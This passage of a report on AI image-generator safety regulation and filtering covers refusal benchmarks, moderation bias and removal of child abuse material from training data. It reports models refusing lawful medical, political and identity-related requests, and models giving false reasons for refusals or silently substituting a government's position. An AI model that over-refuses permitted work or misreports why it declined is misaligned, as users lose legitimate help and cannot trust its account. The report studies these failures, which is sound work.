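A service that stays in the category must, at a minimum:

- prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism;
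- regularly review and test its models for that risk, then promptly adjust them and add mitigations;
- automatically detect CSAM in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it;
- make AI outputs distinguishable from other material, for example by embedding a signal of their origin;
- warn Australian users who look for CSAM that it is criminal, and show links to reporting or support services when their search terms have known associations with child exploitation.

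Providers also have duties on staffing, complaints and terms of use. A service with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also run a yearly programme to invest in safety technology.

The first duty is strict and requires an outcome. Providers must prevent these outputs, whereas elsewhere the standard requires only "appropriate" action, which lets a provider consider the scale and reach of its service. A note to the section softens the duty for providers that lack visibility into their models or control over them, who must rely on whatever other controls they have.

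That note matters because the standard puts a service that supplies a pre-trained model for another business to build into its own product in the lowest risk tier. Pellworth's public website could therefore face the full list, while its sales to the greeting-card shop carry only light duties, such as giving the regulator documents on request and notifying it of certain changes. The shop would face the full list for its card designer. It has never seen the training data, but it could still put a classifier on the outputs. Under the EU test, Pellworth and the shop are each responsible for the system they put on the market.

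The standard also does less for adults. A service that can make an explicit fake of a woman may well fall into the high impact category, but the minimum duties concern child exploitation and terrorism, not whether she consented. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) extends the rules to further material, including pornography, and generally requires high impact generative AI services to assess their risk. Consent is still not the deciding factor, whereas in the EU it is.

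Breaches can lead to civil penalties, injunctions and formal warnings. The regulator has said it will pursue systemic failures rather than isolated incidents, which suits filtering because filters inevitably miss some content.

### China: pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets numerical requirements for generative AI safety. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies have strong reasons to meet it because it supports the official filing and registration of public generative AI services.

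The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, including pornography and the unauthorised use of someone's likeness, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and the disclosure of trade secrets. Much of a Chinese score therefore measures compliance with political censorship, which matters when comparing it with a European score.

| What the assessor checks | Size of the check | Pass mark |
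|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Content the model generates | Test bank of at least 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |

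Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions that a model should refuse, and the other questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. The same standards committee's February 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of those in the second.

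The second bank is the best idea in the standard because it makes wrongful blocks a reason to fail. The standard requires a service to answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal content. Neither the EU test nor the Australian list of minimum duties has an equivalent measure. If refusals by a filter counted, Pellworth, on its invented figures, would fail the first mark because it stops only 90 per cent of prohibited requests, and pass the second because it stops 2 per cent of lawful ones.

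The standard is also unusual in measuring the model's unfiltered output. It defines model-generated content as what comes directly from the model, before any other processing, so an output filter can't help a provider reach the 90 per cent mark. This comes close to requiring safety in the model's parameters. Pellworth's output classifier might help it meet EU requirements, but it wouldn't affect this score.

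The pass marks are averages, which is their weakness. A set of 100 million pictures could pass the manual check with 4 million unacceptable ones in it, and the percentage counts an image of child abuse the same as a leaked trade secret. The check measures common problems well but reveals almost nothing about rare ones, including CSAM, the most serious. If one picture in 100,000 is CSAM, the set contains about 1,000 such pictures, yet a random sample of 4,000 has a 96 per cent chance of containing none. Similarly, a model can fail all 50 test questions about one risk and still score above 97 per cent on a bank of 2,000.

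Some of these gaps can be fixed, since the standard requires companies to update the question banks at least monthly and their lists of at least 10,000 blocked keywords weekly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

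### The UK and the US: mostly after the picture exists

British law applies first to the user. It is now an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent, as it already was to share one. The newer offence was not yet in force when the Grok affair began. Making CSAM, including realistic computer-generated images, has been a crime for decades.

The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove it when they learn of it. As the Grok case showed, these duties largely depend on users sharing material with one another. The exception, for pornographic pictures made in private, does little for victims, because that part of the Act requires age checks to keep children out and doesn't protect the person depicted. Pellworth would therefore take on more duties under the Act by adding a public gallery to its website than by making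 its editor more capable.

In February 2025 the government also introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained an offence of making, adapting or supplying an image generator designed to produce CSAM. Pellworth's lawyers should check before launch which of the bill's provisions are in force, although a general photo editor isn't the kind of tool the original offence described.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic fakes. Its 48-hour removal duty for platforms has applied since 19 May 2026 and includes reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. The duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, so it readily covers X but is hard to apply to a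 private image editor.

Federal law treats CSAM more strictly. Once online services know about apparent CSAM, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearing house. They don't have to look for it, whereas Australia requires high impact services to detect it automatically. Neither the Take It Down Act nor the reporting law requires a provider to test or filter a generator before release. States can add their own duties, and the private lawsuits against xAI may show how far existing liability law covers what these two laws leave out.

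### Outcomes, measures and scores

The five systems differ most in what a company has to prove.

| Law | What it mainly regulates | Who carries the duty | What Pellworth would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | An outcome, judged together with the safeguards against it | Providers; deployers only for deliberate use | Evidence that the whole service reliably prevents prohibited output, and a record of corrections |
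| Australian standard | Mostly measures, with one strict outcome | The service that people in Australia use | Working controls on data, prompts and outputs, or proof that the risk is immaterial |
| Chinese standard | Test scores, plus many measures | Providers of services to the public | Pass marks for data, raw model output and both kinds of refusal |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms' handling of illegal content | Platforms and search services | Little for a private editor; a risk assessment if users can share pictures |
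| US Take It Down Act | Publication, and removal on request | Publishers and platforms | Little for a private editor; a 48-hour removal process if it runs a forum |

An outcome rule stays relevant when the technology changes, and a company can't satisfy it with a filter that fails. But it creates uncertainty, which large companies can afford lawyers to manage and small ones can't. A list of measures is easier to follow and inspect, but a provider can install every item on it and its model can still produce abuse material. Test scores are the easiest to check, but they are also the easiest to train for, particularly if a company writes its own questions.

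The EU has the better starting point for material as harmful as CSAM, because what matters is whether the system produces it. But the EU rule would be fairer to providers if the authorities published test methods and said which results they consider clearly inadequate. China's standard shows that regulators can do this. It also shows that they should score each serious harm separately and count wrongful blocks as well as failures to block harmful content.

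Pellworth can't meet one of these laws and assume that it has met the others. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 10 per cent of test questions passes the Chinese output test, but a model that fulfilled 10 per cent of requests to undress a classmate would probably fail in Europe. The sensible course is to build the controls that Australia lists, test them against the EU's requirement of reliable prevention, and set up a removal process before adding any gallery. Pellworth would then have to decide whether to allow pictures that none of these laws clearly prohibits, starting with bikini pictures.

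## Deciding what to block and how strictly

Besides deciding whether to allow bikini pictures, Pellworth has to decide how many prohibited pictures its filters may miss. An engineer can test a requirement that names a kind of picture, a set of prompts and the highest acceptable number of failures, but not one that only calls for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

*RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how language models handle biology research, includes 15 prompts that ask for dangerous help without any defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. It requires a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. That threshold is a judgement, but anyone can check a model against it. The researchers put each prompt to 19 models five times and counted a block by the hosting service as a refusal.

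### From a duty to a list of harms

Deciding what to block starts with a list of foreseeable harms, and published lists make a useful first draft. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses nine categories for image generators: individuals' private information, organisations' sensitive information, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. Such categories overlap, as *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes of the four it uses to sort 372 studies. A fake nude of a classmate is sexual content, a breach of privacy and harassment, so teams responsible for different categories could each assume that another is dealing with it.

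Pellworth would do better to list prohibited acts, such as undressing a person in a photograph, than prohibited topics. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces a topic-based content policy for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. The policy prohibits nudity, "politicians, ballot-boxes, protests" and images about preventing or diagnosing disease. The nurse's leaflet on breast examination would break both the nudity and disease rules. Filters can use similar topics. *SafeVision* (2025), an image filter with categories matched to company policies, has a political category that includes rallies and memes.

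Next, Pellworth separates material that no purpose can excuse from material that depends on context. CSAM belongs in the first group almost everywhere. Whether to block an intimate picture of an adult depends on her consent, and whether to block a poster mocking a king depends on the country. Whoever writes the definitions has a great deal of power. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical filter for "sexually explicit" images and identified defining the problem as the most consequential stage. Four people can't show how common a fault is, but they were right to focus on the definition, because if it treats two men kissing as explicit, even a perfectly accurate filter will block them every time.

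Pellworth then rates each act for severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how badly the act hurts someone and whether anyone can undo the harm. Likelihood depends on how often people will ask and how easily the system will comply. It is safer to base the limit on severity and use likelihood to decide where most of the testing goes. Multiplying the two scores, as many companies do, works badly here because a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance can get the same result.

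| Tier | Material | Can context make it acceptable? | Pellworth's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSAM | Not for any customer | No permitted rate; one confirmed picture suspends the feature until engineers fix it |
| 2 | Intimate images of real people without consent | Only explicit consent, which the editor can't check | At most 1 violating output per 1,000 prompts that seek them |
| 3 | Lawful edits that often humiliate, such as putting a clothed stranger in a bikini | Often | A written rule for each act, with regular review |
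| 4 | Medical, artistic and ordinary swimwear pictures | Acceptable by default | At most 2% refused |

Some risk remains under the first row, so Pellworth doesn't promise a rate of zero but does commit to responding when something gets through.

For the third row, Pellworth decides that its editor won't put a person from an uploaded photograph into more revealing clothes, though it will retouch a picture taken on a beach. The rule frustrates a woman who wants to see herself in a new swimsuit. Pellworth should record that drawback, why it accepted it, the alternatives it rejected, who made the decision and the date of the next review. If a regulator asks about the rule a year later, Pellworth can then give the reason it had at the time.

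### Testing a restriction for proportionality

Human-rights law offers a way to check such choices. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. Courts then ask whether the restriction advances that aim, whether a milder measure would work just as well, and whether the benefit justifies the loss to the people whose rights it affects.

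The test binds governments, and EU legislators applied it to their own ban in its recitals. Companies have a softer responsibility to respect human rights under United Nations principles. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that this responsibility covers companies that develop AI models. Courts will rarely apply the test to a private company's filter, but its three questions are still a good way to find bad rules.

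A block on generating CSAM easily passes the proportionality test. It is suitable because a blocked request produces no image. It is necessary because the alternatives are weaker. Removal after publication comes too late and never reaches images people keep private, and a warning still lets the offender go ahead. The block restricts very little lawful expression, since police work and authorised safety testing have their own legal exceptions. But a filter that also blocked a survivor's written account of abuse or a helpline poster would fail the test, because these use the vocabulary of abuse without causing the harm.

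Suppose Pellworth proposes to block all nudity to prevent fake nudes, which would also block most pictures about sexual health. The rule is at least partly suitable. It isn't necessary, because Pellworth could block realistic intimate images of identifiable people and still allow anatomical drawings. The balance is also poor. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants frequently made health decisions based solely on what a chatbot told them, and that censorship of information about abortion and contraception was a notable worry. Wrong answers can also hurt people who rely on a chatbot this heavily, which is a reason to make its answers accurate. Refusing to answer leaves them no better informed.

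### How often systems refuse lawful requests

The most relevant evidence for Pellworth comes from image generators. For OVERT, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to write dangerous-sounding prompts for harmless pictures, such as a guide to destroying buildings with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They kept 4,600, favouring those that another model often refused. They tested up to 200 prompts from each category on five systems, along with a matching set of harmful prompts. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether a picture was harmful.

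| System | Harmless sexual-content prompts refused | Harmful sexual-content prompts that yielded no harmful picture | Harmless prompts refused, all nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% | 29.1% |
| DALL·E 3, through its API | 34.0% | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| DALL·E 3, on the web | 36.5% | 100.0% | 51.7% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 39.7% | 2.0% |

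The prompts were designed to provoke errors, so these rates overstate what ordinary customers would see, and the companies have since released newer systems. Two findings still matter to Pellworth. DALL·E 3 refused far more prompts on the web than through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Lipphardt et al. (2026) also found stricter moderation on web interfaces for language models. Pellworth sells access both ways, so it can't assume that testing one covers the other. Some refusals were also backwards. For example, FLUX1.1 Pro and the web version of DALL·E 3 refused a video-game scene about planning heroin routes but accepted a realistic version.

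Newer image systems differ just as widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them with prompts for everyday scenes that left a detail, such as a person's race, unspecified. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of requests, mostly ones touching on race, religion or profession, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3 per cent. The paper doesn't establish that a safety filter caused every missing picture, but a technical fault would be unlikely to concentrate on those subjects.

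A safer system need not refuse more harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and refusal of harmless requests, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but they plot each system several times, once for each broad group of categories. Ranking the five systems by their overall averages gives only 0.7, and DALL·E 3's API was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro. For text, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7 per cent of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 per cent on both. Tightening a particular filter does block more lawful requests, but a company that refuses a lot may simply have a bad filter.

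Chatbots have become more willing to discuss controversial subjects. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models the same 64 lawful but controversial prompts and found fewer refusals than in 2024. It reported in an article on the website of FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, that the refusal rate fell from more than 40 per cent in 2024 to about 25 per cent a year later. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models score almost perfectly on the classic tests of excessive refusal.

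Filters still handle political criticism poorly. The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent about countries that restrict it, although the researchers sent every request from Australia. The Board used few prompts and can't say what caused the difference. But a rule against criticising the king in Thailand should not apply to a user in Sydney.

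For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates were low, at 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 per cent for GPT-5, but they could jump without notice. In early September 2025, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion texts to refusing 20 per cent, citing "potentially dangerous procedural details" in encyclopedia articles. Texas was passing a bill on abortion pills that week, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two are connected. Reciting an article is an unusual task, so the same models might have answered a patient's question.

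Two smaller findings suggest that users cannot rely on explaining a request, or speaking it aloud, to get past a wrongful block. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt mentioned criminal-law work, so stating a professional purpose can backfire. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of harmless requests.

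### Who bears the errors

A moderation service's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five moderation services on about 568,000 texts. Most services wrongly flagged text about at least one identity group at two or three times their overall rate. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes: services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. Majority groups were also affected, and one service wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable AI-oriented texts about men.

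Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar pattern in models' own refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and a related model refused a user who wrote only about being proud to be Jewish. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked to answer an abortion survey as 627 women, refused for 8 to 10 per cent of them, while no other model in the study refused. Its refusal rate was 8.1 per cent for white personas and 75 per cent for those whose race was "Other".

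*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) challenges the usual explanation for over-blocking, that classifiers react to the name of a group. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors involved slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, and the gaps shrank towards zero once the researchers held the wording constant. Black writers who use reclaimed words still get blocked, but engineers now know to collect examples of that usage. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial services also over-blocked reclaimed slurs, as well as dialect and replies that challenge hate speech. The same services missed coded hatred of LGBTQ and disabled people, so some groups suffer from both kinds of error.

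What a model refuses can also depend on the language. DeepSeek refused similar shares of the Wikipedia texts in English and Chinese, about 31 per cent of those on subjects sensitive in China, but different topics triggered refusals in each language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* describes excessive refusal in French and German as little studied. Its researchers had to compile their own lists of refusal phrases because the detector in a leading benchmark works only in English. Pellworth's European customers will write in French and German, so testing in English would tell it little about how their requests would be handled.

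### The free-expression objection

The Future of Free Speech accepts safeguards against CSAM and incitement to violence. It objects that companies write vague rules, apply them to hundreds of millions of people and so decide which lawful ideas are easy to express. Dai, Lurie and colleagues add that a company may suppress lawful speech to avoid liability, a practice called "collateral censorship". Pellworth has this incentive because the EU ban exposes it to a fine for inadequate safeguards but not for refusing the nurse.

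Narrow categories are the best solution because they prevent the mistake rather than address it afterwards. They leave gaps, as X's bikini rule did, so someone has to keep updating them.

A system can also give a partial answer, such as an anatomical drawing instead of a photograph. This helps only if the user learns what is missing. When Cheng and colleagues had a model reword harmless sexual-content prompts, refusals by DALL·E 3's web version fell from 36.5 to 7 per cent, but only 66 per cent of the rewordings kept the original meaning. In a more extreme case, researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it gave the Chinese government's position instead without saying so.

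Explanations for refusals are valuable if they are true. The Oversight Board found that models refused to write flyers criticising some leaders, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for declining to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. The Board wants companies to tell users which restriction applied and which country it came from. Pellworth can do this reliably if it takes the notice from its record of which filter fired, rather than letting a chatbot compose the reason.

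Appeals are the least developed remedy. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that they usually don't explain how to appeal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two social media platforms, Reddit and X, that describe appeals when they discuss moderating AI-generated content. A nurse with a deadline will probably use another tool before anyone reads her appeal, but Pellworth can still use the appeal to find which rule to fix.

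### The requirement for Pellworth's editor

Pellworth now writes its requirement for the photo editor:

- Of every 1,000 test prompts that seek an intimate image of a real person, at most 1 may deliver a violating picture.
- The editor may refuse at most 2 per cent of lawful prompts in each of three classes: medical, art and swimwear. Examples are cropping a photograph of a rash, cleaning up a picture of a nude statue and brightening a beach snapshot.
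- Both limits apply to the complete service, on the website and through the API, and separately in each language that Pellworth supports.
- A refusal means no picture or a blacked-out one. Testers count partial results separately.
- The record lists every kind of lawful request that Pellworth refuses on purpose.

The fourth point matters because people disagree about what a refusal is. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale for text, from a direct answer to a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests. A company could halve its reported refusals by starting to count them one step further along the scale. The last point prevents Pellworth from meeting the 2 per cent limit by declaring awkward requests unacceptable and dropping them from the test.

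The first limit allows a hundredth as many misses as the invented filters described earlier, which cuts the chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts to about 1 per cent. The second limit is also demanding, because in OVERT every system that reliably stopped harmful sexual content refused at least 34 per cent of the harmless prompts. However, Pellworth's everyday prompts should be much easier to judge than OVERT's traps.

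Suppose Pellworth meets both limits, and then its board asks for no more than 1 violating output per 10,000 prompts. The engineers can meet this new limit with the same classifiers by lowering their blocking threshold. These invented figures show the effect on a typical day, when the editor receives 200 medical, 800 art and 1,000 swimwear requests, all lawful.

| Setting | Violating outputs per 10,000 prompts | Medical refused | Art refused | Swimwear refused | Lawful requests refused per day |
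|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 34 |
| Strict | 1 | 3% | 5% | 14% | 186 |

With 100 requests a day for intimate images of real people, the strict setting cuts violating pictures from about 37 a year to about 4. It also adds about 55,000 wrongful refusals a year, or about 1,700 for each picture it prevents. The woman in one of those pictures would think refusing 1,700 holiday photos was justified to prevent it. Refusing medical pictures is harder to defend, because most of them never posed a risk to anyone.

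Pellworth has to accept a trade-off, but it can choose which one. It could pay for better classifiers or for staff to check doubtful cases, though staff checks would delay customers and let strangers see private photographs. It could retrain the model on data without nudity, but the model would lose much of its skill with medical and artistic images. Or it could apply the strict setting only when an upload shows a recognisable person. Close-ups of rashes and photographs of statues would then stay on the standard setting, and nearly all the extra refusals would be for swimwear images.

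Pellworth chooses the last option. It raises the limit for swimwear from 2 to 15 per cent, keeps the limit at 2 per cent for medicine and art, and records why it accepts a worse result for beach photographs.

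## Removing harmful material from training data

Pellworth can begin working towards these limits by filtering the training data. Users can't switch off this filter, and anyone who downloads the weights gets a model that wasn't trained on the removed pictures. But no filter finds everything, and a model can combine what it learned from several harmless pictures to produce a harmful one.

### From sources to records

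Removing harmful material begins with choosing sources, because Pellworth doesn't have to filter pictures it never collects. Excluding pornography sites is a start, but it isn't enough. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traced the known abuse images in one public dataset to mainstream social media as well as popular adult video sites.

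Next, Pellworth checks its files against lists of known illegal ones. It does this with hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from files and uses to recognise copies. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of abuse images they have identified, so Pellworth can find copies without anyone looking at a picture. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Pellworth has to compute the cryptographic hashes before it converts its pictures to a uniform format, because they would no longer match after the conversion.

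Hash lists cover only material that somebody has already found. For everything else, Pellworth needs a classifier that scores each picture and a threshold above which it removes the picture. Thorn warns that generic adult-content filters may miss signals specific to CSAM and recommends specialised tools with expert review.

A ready-made classifier may also have been trained on harmful material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The centre found nearly 680 images of minors in it that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. Of 50 academic projects it looked at, 29 relied on a classifier or model from NudeNet. Pellworth should therefore ask its supplier what data the classifier was trained on.

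Expert review comes after the classifier. Pellworth's own staff can review borderline swimwear and sample pictures on both sides of the threshold to estimate how many the classifier gets wrong. They can't do the same with suspected CSAM, because possessing it is generally a crime even for someone who means to delete it. The Stanford researchers did not view any abuse content, and instead reported their matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and its Canadian counterpart, which confirmed them where it could. Pellworth needs a similar arrangement before it starts scanning.

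Finally, Pellworth records the sources and collection dates, the version of each hash list, the classifier and its threshold, the number of files removed at each step and the sampling results. According to Thorn, the EU's code of practice under the AI Act requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data. The record will also help when Pellworth has to repeat the matching because the hash lists have grown.

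### What researchers found in LAION-5B

Much of this procedure became standard advice because of LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), Thiel searched the dataset with both kinds of hash, with classifiers, and by looking for entries similar to known abuse images. 404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

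Fortune (2023) reported that, before Thiel's finding, researchers had thought generators produced abuse images only by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children. The finding meant that some models had also trained on images of real abuse.

The validated links made up about one entry in 5.8 million, so a random check like the one in the Chinese standard would almost certainly have missed them all.

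LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it that month and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had computed a hash for every picture the year before, for an unrelated security reason, so it could look for matches without opening any links. It compared these hashes with 16.2 million from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, and with more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, many of which probably no longer worked.

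LAION published a dated log with the size of each hash list and the number of matches, which is a good model for Pellworth's records. The log also supports using more than one list, since the Canadian hashes matched 1,129 entries and the British ones matched 18.

Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that many older models trained without such filtering are still readily available, and that screening training data for CSAM is still not universal.

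### How much filtering changes the output

Nobody can lawfully train a test model on CSAM, so researchers study other unwanted material. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times, changing only the training data. They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to identify "unsafe" images in nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm.

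The contamination rate is the share of training images that are unsafe. The original collection held 7.94 million AI-generated images, of which 96,000 were unsafe, so its rate was 1.2 per cent. The researchers removed all 96,000 from the training data for one model. For two others, they added copies of unsafe images until the rate reached 5 per cent for one and 9.6 per cent for the other.

Each finished model then produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. Four classifiers judged the results. These are LlavaGuard's figures:

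| Contamination rate | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts only | Adversarial prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The four judges disagreed considerably about how much of the output was unsafe, with rates ranging from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent for the model trained on no unsafe pictures. But they agreed that more unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, and the difference doesn't seem to be due to chance. When the researchers trained the models with 0 and 1.2 per cent unsafe pictures five times each from different random starts, the average rates of unsafe output were 17.7 and 21.8 per cent.

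Most of the damage comes from the first small share of unsafe pictures. Raising that share from zero to 1.2 per cent adds about 4 points, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 per cent adds less than 1. A company that removes half the unsafe pictures from a heavily contaminated collection may therefore see almost no improvement.

The unsafe rate for harmless prompts stayed around 1 per cent whatever the model had trained on, which the researchers attributed to noise in the classifier. If Pellworth tested only with ordinary customer requests, it couldn't tell whether the training data contained harmful material.

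Friedrich and colleagues also separated the proportion of unsafe pictures from their number. They put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of only 1 million, which raised the contamination rate to 9.6 per cent, and unsafe outputs rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. A collection of 1 million with the original 1.2 per cent rate gave 21.5 per cent, which was not significantly different from the full collection. So the proportion mattered more than the count, at least when every model trained for the same number of steps. (A model trained on only 100,000 pictures did worse than its proportion would predict.)

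Adding clean images to the training data also helps, which is useful for a company that can't find every unsafe one. This is not a defence for holding child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing even one such image is a crime regardless of how many clean images the dataset contains.

Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. The filtered model scored 28.1 on FID and the unfiltered model scored 27.9. FID is a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones as a group, and lower is better. Two other measures, of how well pictures matched their prompts and how much people would like them, also showed no systematic loss. These results are less surprising given that the filter removed only about one picture in eighty. The averages could also hide a loss in a small area that Pellworth cares about, such as medical drawings.

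The effect varied a lot by category. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe training pictures, but at the highest contamination rate they added less than 1 percentage point to unsafe output. The effect was much larger for nudity. At the original 1.2 per cent contamination rate, 4.5 per cent of all outputs counted as nudity, compared with 2.7 per cent after filtering. For Pellworth, whose worst risks are sexual, this is the paper's best argument for filtering, but the model still produced nudes when its training data had no pictures labelled as nudity.

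### What remains after the unsafe pictures are gone

The model trained on "0 per cent" data broke the rules in one out of six outputs. An obvious explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures. The researchers tested this and several other explanations by training more models on data that excluded every picture their filter had labelled unsafe.

| Variation on the 0% model | Unsafe outputs |
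|---|---|
| Standard version | 16.6% |
| Training pictures that all four judges called safe | 13.6% |
| Real web photographs instead of AI-generated pictures | 23.1% |
| A different text encoder, CLIP | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained for safety | 9.6% |
| Standard version, fine-tuned afterwards on safe pictures | 25.3% |

Missed pictures explain only a small part of the rate. Requiring all four judges to agree before keeping a picture discarded another 14.7 per cent of the collection and lowered the rate by 3 points. Real photographs raised the rate, which is a problem for Pellworth because it collects its pictures largely from the web.

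The text encoder turns a prompt into numbers the image generator can use. SafeCLIP is an encoder trained to lose unsafe associations, and using it reduced the remaining unsafe output by about two-fifths, or 7 points. Roughly 2 of those points came from switching to CLIP, and the other 5 from the safety training. A developer has to choose the encoder before the main training run, so this is another decision that Pellworth can't easily postpone.

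Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the unsafe output that remains after filtering to recombination, also called compositional generalisation. An image model learns what many things look like and how captions combine them, so it can draw a giraffe in a spacesuit without having seen one. It can compose a prohibited picture from lawful parts in the same way. For example, it can combine what it has learned about undressed bodies from medical drawings, classical statues and beach photographs with the faces of clothed people. The researchers reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, and did not trace any particular unsafe picture back to its harmless parts.

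Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture is partly chance. The researchers ran 256 of their prompts 16 times each on a filtered model. For 57 per cent of the prompts no attempt produced an unsafe picture, for 2 per cent every attempt did, and for 40 per cent the result varied. A determined user can try again, so a test that runs each prompt once will underestimate how many prompts can produce unsafe pictures.

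The last row of the table, perhaps the most troubling, shows the effect of further training. Developers nearly always train a model further before release, often to make its pictures more attractive. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,000 carefully chosen pictures, all of which the four judges called safe, the filtered model's violation rate rose by 8.7 points and the unfiltered model's rose from 20.6 to 26.6 per cent. Filtering lowered the rate by about 4 points before this step, but by only 1.3 afterwards. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the model more capable and realistic in general, including when it draws something unsafe. Pellworth should therefore measure the violation rate on the final model, not the pre-trained one.

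### Removing one half of the combination

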